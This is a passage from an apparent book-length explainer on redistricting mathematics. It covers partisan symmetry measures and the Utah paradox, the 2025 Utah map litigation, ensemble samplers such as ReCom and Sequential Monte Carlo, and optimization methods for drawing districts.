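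Two invented plans with the right average illustrate this. In the first, the Republican shares are 45%, 78%, 80% and 83.2%, so Democrats win one seat. The mean-median difference is 7.45 points in favor of Republicans. Partisan bias also favors Republicans, because they would still hold three of the four seats after a swing to a tied election. In the second plan, the shares are 68%, 71%, 72% and 75.2%, so Republicans win all four seats. The mean-median difference is almost zero, and a tied election would split the seats two and two. Both measures therefore rate the plan that gives Republicans every seat as fair and the plan that gives Democrats one seat as favoring Republicans.

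DeFord and colleagues named this the Utah paradox. They also generated 100,000 Utah plans, and all 5,734 that had a Democratic seat got scores that supposedly show a large Republican advantage. *Mathematical Analysis of Redistricting in Utah* (2021) describes the same paradox and proposes a different measure.

Defenders of symmetry reasonably answer that nobody should use the test in Utah. Bernard Grofman and Gary King, two of its main proponents, wrote in 2007 that they meant it only for potentially competitive places, and suggested limiting it to those where each party has between 40% and 60% of the vote. But DeFord and colleagues found that the test can fail inside that range too. In Texas, where a Republican won about 58% of the vote in the 2012 Senate race, plans with an extreme number of Republican seats were more than twice as common among those with near-perfect mean-median scores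 as in the whole sample. The mean-median difference worked better in North Carolina, where the vote was closer to even, but a mapmaker there could still choose from hundreds of plans that gave Republicans ten of 13 seats with nearly perfect symmetry.

A believer in symmetry could reply that it is meant to ensure that either party would win the same share of seats with the same share of votes, not to limit a party's seats. DeFord and colleagues accept that this position is coherent. In Utah, however, Democrats would get a fair share of seats under this standard if they tied the vote, which they have almost no chance of doing.

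### The tests that Utah wrote into law

*Ruling and Order* (2025), by Judge Dianna Gibson, gives the background to the dispute over Utah's congressional map, which she decided. In 2018, voters passed Proposition 4, which banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favor a party. It required officials to check maps with the best available methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry". The Legislature repealed it in 2020, and in 2021 enacted a map that split Salt Lake County, where most of the state's Democrats live, among all four districts. Republicans won all four seats in 2022 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map* (2026). In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court had already closed federal courts to claims of partisan gerrymandering.

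In August 2025, Gibson ruled that the repeal violated the state constitution, restored Proposition 4 and threw out the map. She had said that the "general, non-specific nature of the language" in Proposition 4 left the Legislature some discretion over which statistical methods to use, according to the Utah public radio station KUER (2025).

On October 6, lawmakers used that discretion. They enacted a new plan, Map C, along with a bill called S.B. 1011. The text of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), sets three tests for congressional maps:

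- Partisan bias. Average the results of the last three elections for president, governor, attorney general, treasurer and auditor. Shift every district by the same amount until the statewide vote is tied. Each party must then win exactly two of the four seats.
- Mean-median difference. It can't exceed 2%.
- Ensemble analysis. Generate at least 4,000 plans by computer, rank the districts in each from worst to best for one party, and average the vote share at each rank. A plan's "ranked marginal deviation" is the square root of its average squared distance from those averages. A proposed plan fails if its deviation is larger than that of 95% of the ensemble. The comparison then has to be repeated after removing every simulated plan that fails the partisan bias test.

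The bill required judges to base any review of partisan favoritism on these three tests. It applied them to congressional maps but not to the Legislature's own districts, which Gibson found would all have failed for favoring Republicans.

The plaintiffs, led by the League of Women Voters of Utah (2025), argued that the tests severely weakened Proposition 4's ban. Their strongest evidence came from applying the partisan bias test to simulated plans. One of their experts, Jowei Chen, the political scientist whose Florida simulations showed how a blind map can favor a party, generated 10,000 plans designed to follow Proposition 4's other criteria. Of these, 9,993 had a Democratic-leaning district, and only five of those passed the test. Six of the seven plans in which every district leaned Republican passed.

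The Legislature's own simulations showed the same pattern as Chen's. Among the 100,000 plans that its expert, Sean Trende, produced, about 11% of those with a Democratic district passed the test, compared with about 86% of those without one. Chen called the test "essentially just a filter" for whether a plan has a Democratic district. That is a little too strong, since thousands of Trende's plans with such a district passed.

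When Trende removed the plans that failed the partisan bias test, he also changed the baseline for the ensemble test. In his full set, Map C had a larger deviation than 94% of the plans, just under the limit. Among the remaining plans, it had a larger deviation than only 65%, because the removal had eliminated most of the plans with a Democratic district and made a map without one look more typical.

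### The ruling and the new map

The Utah Legislature (2025) argued in its brief that Map C passed every test in the law and that Trende had drawn it without consulting partisan data. It also fairly objected that the plaintiffs relied on the efficiency gap, although their expert Christopher Warshaw had left small states out of his efficiency gap analyses in earlier cases. Both of the plaintiffs' proposed maps failed under the law's tests.

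On November 10, 2025, Gibson rejected the Legislature's case and blocked both S.B. 1011 and Map C, finding that the bill probably violated the voters' constitutional right to reform their government. The partisan bias test assumes a tied election, but Republicans had won every statewide race in the bill's index for 25 years, nearly always by more than 20 points. The Legislature's expert witness Jonathan Katz, an authority on partisan symmetry, offered no opinion on whether the test suited Utah. On cross-examination, he acknowledged writing that the promise of symmetry "seems empty" where one party is sure of its majority.

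Gibson also objected to how Trende had drawn Map C, with each precinct's partisan data displayed on the screen. He said he had not used it. She found that the map split cities and counties more than necessary. The choice before her looked like this, using the figures in her ruling:

| | Map C (Legislature) | Map 1 (plaintiffs) | Map 2 (plaintiffs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share in least Republican district | 56.1% | about 43% | about 47% |
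| Partisan bias test | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Size of mean-median difference (limit 2) | 1.45 | 5.82 | 2.38 |
| Efficiency gap | 11.7% Republican | 2.4% Democratic | 0.8% Democratic |
| Deviation test, using Chen's ensemble | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Cities split | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| County divisions | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The judge adopted Map 1, which has a district in northern Salt Lake County. It began as one of Chen's 10,000 simulated plans, and another of the plaintiffs' experts made small adjustments without looking at partisan data. A computer drew most of Utah's new map, but people chose the criteria, picked the plan and persuaded the judge to prefer it.

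The Utah Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by the Legislature in February 2026. A group including two of Utah's Republican members of Congress also sued in federal court to restore the 2021 map, but the court refused, as the League of Women Voters' *VICTORY* (2026) reports.

On November 3, 2026, the Democrat Ben McAdams won the new 1st District, leading 72% to 25% in early returns (Gehrke 2026, *Utah will again have a Democrat in Congress*). Republicans won the 3rd District, according to KSL's *Celeste Maloy wins election in 3rd District, AP projects*. They also won the 4th, by 53.2% to 39.8% in the unofficial count reported in The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. Rep. Mike Kennedy wins by double-digits in 4th Congressional District* (2026). In the 2nd, the Republican Blake Moore declared victory on election night, although Huntsman (2026), in *First, Second, Third and Fourth District Races*, described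 his lead the next day as small.

The experts' index of past elections had put the Republican share of the 1st District at about 43%. Early returns are incomplete, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats, but a gap this large between the index and the returns suggests that past statewide races may predict a particular contest poorly. It also means that the seat at the center of the dispute was not competitive, so Map 1 met the goal of giving Democrats representation but not the separate goal of giving voters a close race.

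### Do several measures together solve the problem?

Experts on both sides in Utah agreed that no single formula should decide whether a map is fair. The advice from Michael Barber, who testified for the Legislature, was to use several suitable measures, compare each with a neutral ensemble, and then "read them together." Katz likewise said that he would not rely on one or two rigid cutoffs. Using several measures is the best response to the problems above because any one formula can misjudge some plans, but an extreme plan should look bad on most of them.

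In the toy state, proportionality, the efficiency gap and the mean-median difference all show that the mixed plan favors Red, so a panel of measures would detect the bias. For the row plan, proportionality and the efficiency gap show a large advantage for Blue, but the mean-median difference and symmetry are perfect, so someone would still have to decide which measures to believe.

Judge Gibson faced the same problem in Utah, where Map C passed the partisan bias and mean-median tests. She gave those results little or no weight because of the paradox. Her decision was sound, since the mathematics shows in advance that the two scores will mislead in a state like Utah. But it means that the panel's overall result depended on a judge's choice of which tests to count.

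The measures she did accept overlap a good deal. Compared with Chen's plans, Map C was an extreme outlier in the Republican share of its least Republican district, in how much its districts' vote shares varied, and in its ranked marginal deviation. In a four-district state, all three depend heavily on whether northern Salt Lake County stays together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

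Partisan fairness results also depend on the ensemble of simulated plans used for comparison. Map C's deviation was larger than that of 83% of Barber's plans, 94% of Trende's and 99.99% of Chen's. Gibson had good reasons to trust Chen's set over the others. Trende's program ignored the boundaries of several counties, and nearly half the plans in one of his sets had districts in disconnected pieces. Barber's program did not recognize Salt Lake County as a county, so it could split the county freely.

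Still, honest researchers can get very different baselines. Republicans won every seat in about 94% of the Utah plans that DeFord and colleagues generated, compared with 0.07% of Chen's. DeFord and colleagues used the 2016 Senate race and didn't try to keep cities and counties whole, while Chen used 17 statewide contests and followed Proposition 4's criteria in order. DeFord and colleagues wrote that a Republican sweep in Utah was in some sense typical and need not count as a gerrymander.

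The choice of election also matters for the efficiency gap, which Gibson considered one of the best symmetry measures for Utah. If Republicans have 66% of the vote, the equal-turnout formula gives a Republican sweep of all four seats a gap of 18% in their favor, and a 3–1 split a gap of 7% in the Democrats' favor. At the 71.55% Republicans won in the 2016 Senate race, the gaps are about 7% and 18%, so the sweep is fairer by this measure. The two gaps are equal in size at 68.75%. Warshaw reduced this problem by averaging over many elections, but the average still depends on which elections are included. When Barber left out the 2022 Senate race, in which an independent ran instead of a Democrat, Map C's gap rose from 11.7% to about 18%.

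These points do not justify Map C, which had unnecessary splits and remained an outlier when Chen compared it with only those of Trende's plans that had fewer county divisions. Several measures together can identify a plan like that if people first agree on the criteria for the comparison, but they help much less in choosing between plans that are not extreme. Map 2 had a smaller efficiency gap than Map 1, passed the partisan bias test and came closer to the mean-median limit, while Map 1 was more typical of Chen's ensemble. Choosing which measure mattered most therefore determined which map to use and whether the Democratic-leaning district would be about 43% or 47% Republican.

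## What a sample of simulated maps assumes

In the Utah case, the same map was an extreme outlier in one expert's sample of simulated maps but not in another's. No one can judge such a result without knowing how the program drew the simulated maps.

Researchers turned to ensembles partly because no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the single best map, even if people agree on how to score maps. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon add in *Recombination* (2019) that optimization is hard to use for judging a proposed plan, because the people who drew it had to consider many criteria that the score leaves out. An ensemble lets an analyst ask the more modest question of how unusual the plan is among maps of the same state that follow the same rules.

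Outlier analysis compares a state's real plan with simulated ones. The analyst writes the state's rules into a program, which generates thousands or millions of plans without any data on parties. The analyst then adds up the votes from past elections inside each simulated district and checks where the real plan falls in the range of results. *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions* (Cannon, Duchin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a group with 40% of the vote that tends to win 25% to 35% of the districts in the simulated plans. Where the group's voters live is enough to explain the shortfall if the real plan gives it 30% of the districts, but not if the plan gives it 10%. Accounting for where voters live is a big advantage over the partisan fairness formulas, which ignore it.

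A state has too many possible plans to list, so an ensemble is a tiny sample of them. The sampling algorithm determines which plans are likely to appear in it.

### From flipping precincts to redrawing districts

A sample that gives every valid plan the same chance will consist almost entirely of absurd maps. Becker and Solomon looked at every way to divide a 6×6 grid into four equal districts. The plans had between 12 and 28 cut edges, and more than 93% had at least 21, because there are more ways to draw a winding boundary than a straight one. The imbalance gets worse as maps get bigger. They write that in a full-sized state, more than 99.999% of contiguous and balanced plans have shapes too wild for anyone to consider. Giving every plan the same chance may also be impractical. Cannon and colleagues cite a proof that a fast way to do this for every map of a broad type would also give fast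 randomized methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Many early ensembles came from a flip walk. The program starts with a valid plan and repeatedly moves a random precinct on a district border into the neighboring district. If a move breaks a rule, the program cancels it and tries another. This is a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current plan. If the walk can reach every plan and runs for long enough, the starting plan stops mattering and each plan appears with a fixed long-run probability. Statisticians then say the chain has mixed.

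Flip walks mix very slowly. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon ran one on a 100×100 grid with ten districts, and the starting pattern was still clearly visible after a million steps. The walk had not mixed even after a billion steps. In the toy state of 25 voters, a flip walk that required exactly equal populations could never move, because moving one voter would leave districts of four and six.

Their alternative, recombination or ReCom, redraws two whole districts at a time:

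1. Merge two neighboring districts.
2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged area. This is a set of links between neighboring precincts that connects all of them without forming a loop.
3. Look for a link whose removal would leave two pieces with equal populations, within the tolerance. If there isn't one, draw another tree.
4. Cut that link. The two pieces become the new districts, and the program moves on to another pair.

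In the toy state's row plan, Blue wins all five seats. Merging any two neighboring rows gives a 2×5 block with 209 spanning trees, of which 111 have a link that splits the block into two districts of five voters. Of these 111 trees, 96 produce two districts that each contain a 2×2 square, ten produce a pair of L shapes, and five give back the original rows. Red has a majority in one of the new districts in every case except the last. If all trees are equally likely, a program that starts from the row plan and has no data on voters therefore has about a 95% chance of ending Blue's sweep in its first step.

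The number of trees that can produce a particular pair of districts is the number of spanning trees of one district, times the number for the other, times the number of links between them. For a pair of rows, this is 1 × 1 × 5 = 5. For a pair of districts that each contain a 2×2 square, it is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48, and there are two such pairs.

With three or more districts, nobody has an exact formula for the probabilities that ReCom settles into. Cannon and colleagues fixed this with a version called reversible ReCom, which accepts a new pair of districts with probability 1 divided by the number of links between them, and otherwise keeps the old plan. In the toy example, this turns the 48s into 16s and the 5s into 1s. Once the chain has mixed, it moves from any plan to any other exactly as often as it moves back. This property, called reversibility, lets researchers calculate the target distribution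 (the probabilities with which the algorithm is designed to draw each plan).

They tested it on a 7×7 grid with seven districts, where they could compare the sample with a full list of plans. After a million steps, the cut-edge counts were nearly identical to the correct ones. Montana has only two congressional districts, so it allows a similar check on ordinary ReCom. *A retrospective analysis of Montana's 2020 congressional redistricting map* (2024) found that repeated plans distorted the spread of population deviations in one ensemble, although its distinct plans matched the full list well.

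Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) builds many maps in parallel, one district at a time, rather than moving from one complete plan to the next. In each round, the program draws a random tree over the unassigned part of each map and cuts off a piece with the right population. It then weights each partial map to correct for how likely it was to draw that map, and uses the weights to choose at random which maps to continue. It may copy a partial map with a large weight several times and drop one with a small weight.

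Because SMC needs no starting plan, Dingus, Zhu and Gonatas (2022), in *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses*, treat it as the standard for other samplers whenever it converges. They are too generous in describing its plans as uncorrelated, because the copying can leave many maps with the same districts. Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025), in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, cite a study that found problematic levels of this repetition. SMC can also reach a point where the remaining land can't form valid districts. Dingus and colleagues could not get it to converge for Pennsylvania's 203-seat House. *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (2026) applies newer versions to that chamber and to Irish constituencies, which elect several members each.

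### The preference built into the sampler

Reversible ReCom draws plans from the spanning-tree distribution. If τ(*D*) is the number of spanning trees of district *D*, then

probability of a plan ∝ τ(*D*₁) × τ(*D*₂) × … × τ(*D*ₖ)

Strips and L shapes have one spanning tree each, because their links form no loops. In a district with a 2×2 square, four links form a loop, and removing any one of them leaves a tree, so the district has four spanning trees. The table gives the resulting weights for the three familiar plans and for the more compact plan described earlier, whose bottom row is one district and whose other four districts are built around 2×2 squares.

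| | Row plan | Column plan | Mixed plan | Block plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with a 2×2 square | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| Cut edges | 20 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Seats | Blue 5, Red 0 | Blue 3, Red 2 | Red 3, Blue 2 | Blue 3, Red 2 |

If only the first three plans existed, the sampler would pick the mixed plan 16 times in 18, so the minority would win a majority of seats 89% of the time. With the block plan included, that falls to about 6%. The sampler does not weight plans by party, but it weights some shapes much more heavily than others, and because of where the voters live, this makes some seat outcomes more likely than others.

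In the toy state, each of the 4,006 plans has a weight of exactly 4 to the power of (20 − cut edges), so each additional cut edge makes a plan a quarter as likely. Real maps don't follow such an exact rule, but Cannon and colleagues cite a proof of a similar exponential relationship. A state that asks for "compact" districts has not said how much less likely a plan should become with each additional cut edge, but the sampler still applies a specific ratio.

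Cannon and colleagues argue that this is an excellent default. It keeps borders short without extra settings, and it favors districts whose precincts have many connections, which may correspond to real communities. The alternatives also build in preferences. A uniform sampler would fill the ensemble with snakelike districts that no legislature would adopt, so what counts as typical in it would be of little use to a court. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon say that a simple formula for the distribution is neither necessary nor sufficient in practice. They prefer an explanation of which plans the sampler favors and how this matches the law, along with evidence that the results hold up under different settings.

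This is the right standard, but it is hard to meet because the spanning-tree distribution is convenient to sample from. *Metropolized Forest Recombination for Monte Carlo Sampling of Graph Partitions* (2019) describes a method that lets the analyst specify a different target distribution by tracking a tree inside each district as well as the districts themselves. Such methods slow down as the target moves away from tree counts. *The Marked Edge Walk* (2025) gives an example in which the enacted plan has 72 cut edges, and samplers that rely on tree counts would have trouble producing enough similarly uneven plans. So if a state's mapmakers give compactness less weight than the sampler does, their maps may look odd simply because the sampler rarely draws similar ones.

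### Samplers compared on the same state

Dingus and colleagues ran several samplers on Pennsylvania's 17 congressional districts. They compared the results with the map that the state adopted and with one that its legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Using elections from 2016 to 2020, Democrats would win an average of 9.5 seats under the adopted map and 8.4 under the vetoed one. The ensembles gave these averages:

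| Ensemble | Average Democratic seats | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ReCom, starting from the adopted map | 9.22 | 0.24 |
| ReCom, starting from the vetoed map | 8.65 | 0.12 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 8.71 | 0.27 |
| Random trees, no limits on splitting counties or towns | 8.40 | 0.45 |

Which of the two maps looks unusual depends on the ensemble used for comparison. The adopted map is about 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the ensemble in the top row, which is unremarkable, while the vetoed map is 3.5 below it. In the SMC ensemble, the adopted map is 2.9 standard deviations above the average and the vetoed map is only 1.2 below.

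The two ReCom runs used the same elections and the same limits on splits, and differed only in their starting maps, so they had clearly not mixed. The cause was probably Pennsylvania's rule against dividing its 67 counties and 2,570 municipalities. The program enforced the rule by rejecting any plan with too many splits, and only a few percent of its proposals survived. Without the rule, successive plans became nearly uncorrelated within about 50 steps. Dingus and colleagues call the constrained ReCom results "indicative only". An expert who reported just one of these runs would have given a court a precise but misleading number. Running the program again from another starting map would have exposed the problem.

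Longer runs can avoid it. Tapp and colleagues built 315 ensembles for the congressional and state legislative districts of seven states. Most came from runs of 50 million steps, from which they kept every 2,500th plan. They ran the standard version from five different starting maps for each of the 21 state and chamber combinations, and the results were almost identical. They then changed one setting at a time. The table shows how much these changes affected the average number of Democratic seats in some of the chambers.

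| Chamber (seats) | Tighter population limit | Strongest preference for whole counties | Different choice of districts and trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, Congress (8) | −0.01 | −0.34 | +0.11 |
| Wisconsin Senate (33) | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Wisconsin Assembly (99) | +0.09 | +0.69 | −0.34 |
| Florida, Congress (28) | +0.01 | +0.55 | −0.29 |
| North Carolina House (120) | 0.00 | +0.74 | −0.04 |
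| New York Assembly (150) | +0.08 | +0.47 | +0.56 |
| Average of all 21 | +0.01 | +0.10 | −0.01 |

The population limit hardly affects the results. Halving the permitted deviation, from 1% to 0.5% for Congress and from 5% to 2.5% for state legislatures, always changed the average by less than a tenth of a seat. *Redistricting* (2017), an early study of North Carolina, also found no significant change when it lowered the limit from 1% to 0.5%, even though doing so eliminated over half of the plans. This is reassuring because real congressional districts often have almost exactly equal populations, and simulated ones rarely do.

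The preference for whole counties matters more. The program gives each link between precincts a random weight and adds extra weight to links that cross a county line. It then picks the spanning tree with the lowest total weight, which tends to avoid such links. This preference helps Democrats in some places and hurts them in others, even within Wisconsin. The last column shows the effect of picking pairs of districts regardless of the length of their shared border, and of drawing all spanning trees with equal probability instead of taking the one with the lowest weight. Few people outside the field would recognize these as political choices, but they change the result in the New York Assembly by about half a seat.

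All of these changes are smaller than one seat. If a plan gives a party five more seats than the ensemble's average, none of these settings will explain the difference. A claim that depends on half a seat is much weaker, especially in a small delegation like Wisconsin's.

Other results are less stable. The strongest county preference reduced the average number of competitive districts in the Wisconsin Assembly by 2.76. It also tended to raise the average margin of victory in most states, and Tapp and colleagues explain why. Define the margin as the winner's vote share minus one half, and assume equal turnout. Let *S*_D and *S*_R be the surplus votes in districts that Democrats and Republicans win, as shares of all votes. The average margin is then *S*_D + *S*_R, and the Democrats' statewide share is *V* = ½ + *S*_D − *S*_R. Combining the two gives

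average margin = (½ − *V*) + 2*S*_D

The statewide vote is fixed, so the average margin rises whenever Democrats win their own districts by larger margins. More compact districts tend to keep more of a party's strongholds whole, which is likely to raise the average margin even when the number of seats each party wins barely changes. Keeping counties whole therefore tends to conflict with having close races.

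The study also shows that sampling from an exactly known target distribution can be much less efficient. Cannon and colleagues got good samples from reversible ReCom for congressional districts in Virginia and Pennsylvania, but larger chambers are harder to sample. For the New York Assembly, Tapp and colleagues ran it for a billion steps and kept 20,000 plans, which for the worst-behaved measure carried about as much information as 46 independent ones. The 20,000 plans from the standard version were equivalent to almost 16,000 independent ones. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) likewise predicts that people will keep using ordinary ReCom because it takes less computation. So analysts of large chambers often have to choose between a sampler with a known target and one that mixes well.

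These comparisons hold most of the specification fixed. Tapp and colleagues used the same precincts and the same blend of elections throughout, and drew every ensemble with samplers from the ReCom family. In Utah, using different elections and reading the rules differently changed a Republican sweep from the typical result to a very rare one. How people write down the rules can matter far more than the sampler's settings. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon list some of the decisions this requires, such as whether to count the counties a plan splits or measure how badly it splits them, and whether to judge a plan by its worst district or by the average.

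### Testing a plan without waiting for the chain to mix

In 2017, Maria Chikina, Alan Frieze and Wesley Pegden published a test that works even if the random walk has not mixed. The analyst starts a reversible random walk at the plan in question and records, for example, how Republican each plan along the way is. They proved that if the original plan is drawn at random from the walk's target distribution, the chance that it is among the most extreme fraction ε of plans on the walk is at most √(2ε), however short the walk is. For example, a plan drawn this way has at most a 0.0014 chance, or about 1 in 700, of being among the most Republican one-millionth of plans on the walk.

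The limit is larger than ε because neighboring plans on a walk are similar and the plan being tested is at one end. When a sequence drifts, its ends are more likely than its middle to be extreme.

The test gives a rigorous reason to reject the idea that a plan was drawn at random from the target distribution, without guessing how long to run the program. Cannon and colleagues point out that the walk may only explore plans close to the original, so the test can't show what number of seats would be normal for the state. The test also depends on the target distribution as much as any ensemble does. If the target gives nearly all its weight to plans that no state would adopt, showing that a real plan didn't come from it proves very little.

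To find a normal range, analysts still need a broad sample. The ALARM Project, a research group based at Harvard, has published one for every state with more than one congressional district. It used SMC to generate 5,000 plans for each state, with instructions based on that state's rules. In 2023, Christopher Kenny and colleagues compared these plans with the maps states adopted after the 2020 census. They found that both parties had gerrymandered, but that most of the effect canceled out nationally, leaving Republicans with about two extra seats in the U.S. House. Those two seats are measured against the simulated average, which already includes any advantage a party gets from geography or from the rules that ALARM coded.

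### Harder targets and worst cases

Keeping communities of interest together is a common legal criterion, but most ensembles leave it out because it is difficult to express as a number. *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (McWhorter, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) builds it into the target distribution for Missouri's eight congressional districts, using 808 public submissions from 2021 in which people marked their communities on a map. One score is the share of these communities that a plan keeps whole. Another score uses 35 clusters of submissions and gives a plan partial credit when most of a cluster stays in one district. A setting controls how strongly the sampler favors plans with high scores.

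With the setting at zero, the sampled plans kept just over 62% of the communities whole on average, about the same as Missouri's enacted map. Raising it changed the second most Democratic district from a toss-up to reliably Democratic and made the most Democratic one less lopsided. The program had no instruction to help Democrats. Missouri's Democrats are concentrated in Kansas City and St. Louis, at opposite ends of the state, and keeping the communities in each place whole seems to give each city its own Democratic district.

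At the strongest setting for the whole-community score, the sampler split 16.1% of communities more often than it had at zero, and the chance of splitting one of them rose from 15.7% to 85.1%. McWhorter and colleagues also replaced nine real submissions with fake ones, because party operatives in California and Florida had organized public testimony in earlier redistricting rounds. At strong settings, the manipulation worked under the cluster score, which kept the fake community together more often, but failed under the whole-community score, which split it more often. Beyond a certain strength the chains stopped mixing, so a state that wanted to give communities even more weight could not get a trustworthy ensemble this way.

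Wang, Herschlag and colleagues (2026) address this kind of problem in *Towards Stratified Sampling for Redistricting Plans*. Stratified sampling divides the possible plans into overlapping groups, samples within each group, and combines the results using weights, so that the program also visits regions it would otherwise rarely reach. Sensible groups of maps are hard to define. To form theirs, the researchers took 50,000 plans for Connecticut's five districts, sorted the individual districts into clusters of similar ones, and described each plan by the clusters its districts resemble. They have built and tested the groups but not yet a complete sampler, so it is too early to know how much time the method saves.

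Gold (2026), in *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function*, also showed how badly ReCom can fail by constructing three-district plans on a square grid that it almost never leaves. Every possible merger of two districts produces two large areas joined by a long corridor two squares wide, with a third area attached to the middle by a narrow connection. Any balanced division must split part of the corridor lengthwise, putting its two lanes in different districts. But a random tree almost always has several links across the corridor in each half, so cutting one link can't separate the lanes. If each half of the corridor is *m* squares long, the chance that a tree allows a balanced cut is at most about 2 × (8/9)^(*m*/2). This bound is roughly 1 in 65,000 at *m* = 200 and shrinks exponentially as *m* grows.

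This proves that ReCom does not mix quickly from every starting plan. It gives little reason to distrust existing ensembles, since the plans have long tendrils that almost any compactness rule would exclude. Gold also cites a proof that balanced cuts are reasonably common on well-shaped grids. The population rule causes much of the difficulty. *On the Complexity of Sampling Redistricting Plans* (2022) shows that without this rule, a variant of ReCom can sample from the spanning-tree distribution in little more time than it takes to read the map. But no theorem yet establishes how many steps are enough for a real state, so the evidence has to come from checks like restarting from different maps.

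### What an unusual plan proves

When an ensemble has mixed and its rules match the law, an extreme result is strong evidence that something other than those rules shaped the plan. Courts have relied on this reasoning in several states. Cannon and colleagues add that the comparison can't show whether a purpose outside those rules was self-serving or benign. A mapmaker may have been protecting an incumbent, or keeping together a community the program had no data on.

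People often read too much into a result in the middle of the range. Dingus and colleagues quote a comparison with height by Becker and others. A woman who is six feet tall is unusual, and one can look for reasons, but nobody would conclude that 5'4" is a better height than 5'5" just because it is the median. A Florida map that gave Republicans three-fifths of the districts in a tied election would be typical of Chen and Rodden's simulations, but more simulations can't show whether it would be fair.

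Some people think the typical plan is fair. They argue that nobody chose where voters live, that the rules apply to both parties, and that correcting the result would require the kind of partisan line-drawing reformers want to stop. This is a reasonable position about who is to blame, and it resembles Vickrey's hope for a fair procedure whose results nobody can foresee.

Ensembles make the partisan effects of a rule easy to foresee. Tapp and colleagues' figures for Wisconsin show that a strong preference for whole counties slightly helps Democrats in the Assembly and slightly hurts them in Congress. In Missouri, a party could find out that giving more weight to communities of interest would gain it close to a safe seat, then argue for doing so on the grounds that communities matter. That argument might be sincere, and even right. But if parties can simulate a rule's effects before they debate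 it, they can choose a baseline for the seats it produces, and the map they want will then look typical.

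## Searching for the best map

Random sampling shows which maps are typical under a set of rules, but it is slow to find rare ones. Someone who wants the most compact map of a state, or the one that gives a party the most seats, instead uses an optimization program, which changes plans to improve a score.

### How the programs search

The simplest method is hill climbing. The program makes a small change, such as moving one precinct to a neighboring district, and keeps it only if the score improves, as Nagel's program did in 1965. It eventually reaches a local optimum, a plan that no small change can improve, even though a very different plan might score much better.

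Simulated annealing gets out of these traps by sometimes accepting a worse plan. If a change worsens the score by Δ, the program accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. At *T* = 2, the program has a 37% chance of accepting a change that worsens the score by 2. At *T* = 0.5, the chance is under 2%. The program therefore explores widely at the start and accepts few worse plans near the end.

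Short bursts are a newer method that needs no temperature. The program takes a few random steps, say ten, with a sampler like ReCom, ignoring the score. It then starts the next burst from the best plan it visited. *The Rise of the Hal-mander* (Levin 2023), a legal study of automated redistricting, also describes evolutionary algorithms, which combine two "parent" plans into a new one.

Integer programming turns the whole problem into equations. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if precinct *i* belongs to the district centered on precinct *j*, and 0 if not. With *p*ᵢ for population and *d*ᵢⱼ for distance, a compactness objective like the one Weaver and Hess used is to minimize

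Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ *d*ᵢⱼ² *x*ᵢⱼ

under the conditions that every precinct has exactly one district, that there are *k* centers, and that every district's population is within the legal limits. Contiguity takes further equations. The solver begins by letting precincts belong partly to one district and partly to another. This easier problem gives a limit that no real plan can beat. The solver then splits the problem into cases and discards any case whose limit is worse than the best plan found so far. If it finishes, it has proved that no plan scores better, which none of the other methods can do. The trouble is size, since a state with 5,000 precincts has 25 million of these variables.

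### Weights and the Pareto frontier

Most people want more than one thing from a map, and the usual way to handle this is to add the criteria together with weights. Suppose a program has to choose among the four plans already described for the toy state, and wants few cut edges and many close districts (those decided by one vote). It minimizes

cut edges − *w* × close districts

where *w* is the number of extra cut edges that one more close district is worth.

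| | Cut edges | Close districts | Score at *w* = 0.9 | Score at *w* = 1.1 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plan | 20 | 5 | 15.5 | **14.5** | Blue 5, Red 0 |
| Mixed plan | 18 | 3 | 15.3 | 14.7 | Red 3, Blue 2 |
| Block plan | 16 | 1 | **15.1** | 14.9 | Blue 3, Red 2 |
| Column plan | 20 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | Blue 3, Red 2 |

Raising the weight of a close district from 0.9 to 1.1 cut edges makes Red lose both its seats, even though the score treats the parties identically. Few legislators could explain why one weight is better than the other.

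The alternative is to leave out the weights and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of plans that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. Three of the four plans are on it, but the column plan isn't, because the block plan has fewer cut edges and more close districts.

A weighted sum can miss parts of the frontier. The mixed plan never wins outright, and ties with the other two only at *w* = 1. If it had 19 cut edges instead of 18, it would still be on the frontier, but it would not win at any weight. A program can find such plans by turning one criterion into a constraint. If it minimizes cut edges while requiring at least three close districts, it returns the mixed plan. The statistician Cory McCartan has adapted short bursts for the same purpose, so that the program keeps a set of unbeaten plans and starts new bursts from them.

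A frontier is more transparent than a single weighted score because it shows how much improving a plan on one criterion worsens it on others. But somebody still has to pick a plan from the frontier, usually knowing which party each one helps. A frontier also becomes less useful as people add criteria. If the toy state's legislators also cared about proportionality and the convex hull score, all four plans would be on the frontier, so the method wouldn't rule out any of them.

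### What the trade-offs look like in real states

How much compactness a plan has to give up for partisan symmetry varies a lot between states. Schutzman measured this trade-off for North Carolina's 13 congressional districts and the 18 that Pennsylvania then had. His program started from many random plans and made small random changes that improved the average Polsby-Popper score, partisan symmetry or both. To score symmetry, he used uniform swing to estimate how many seats each party would win at every possible vote share, then measured the gap between the two parties' curves, with a score of 1 meaning that the curves are identical.

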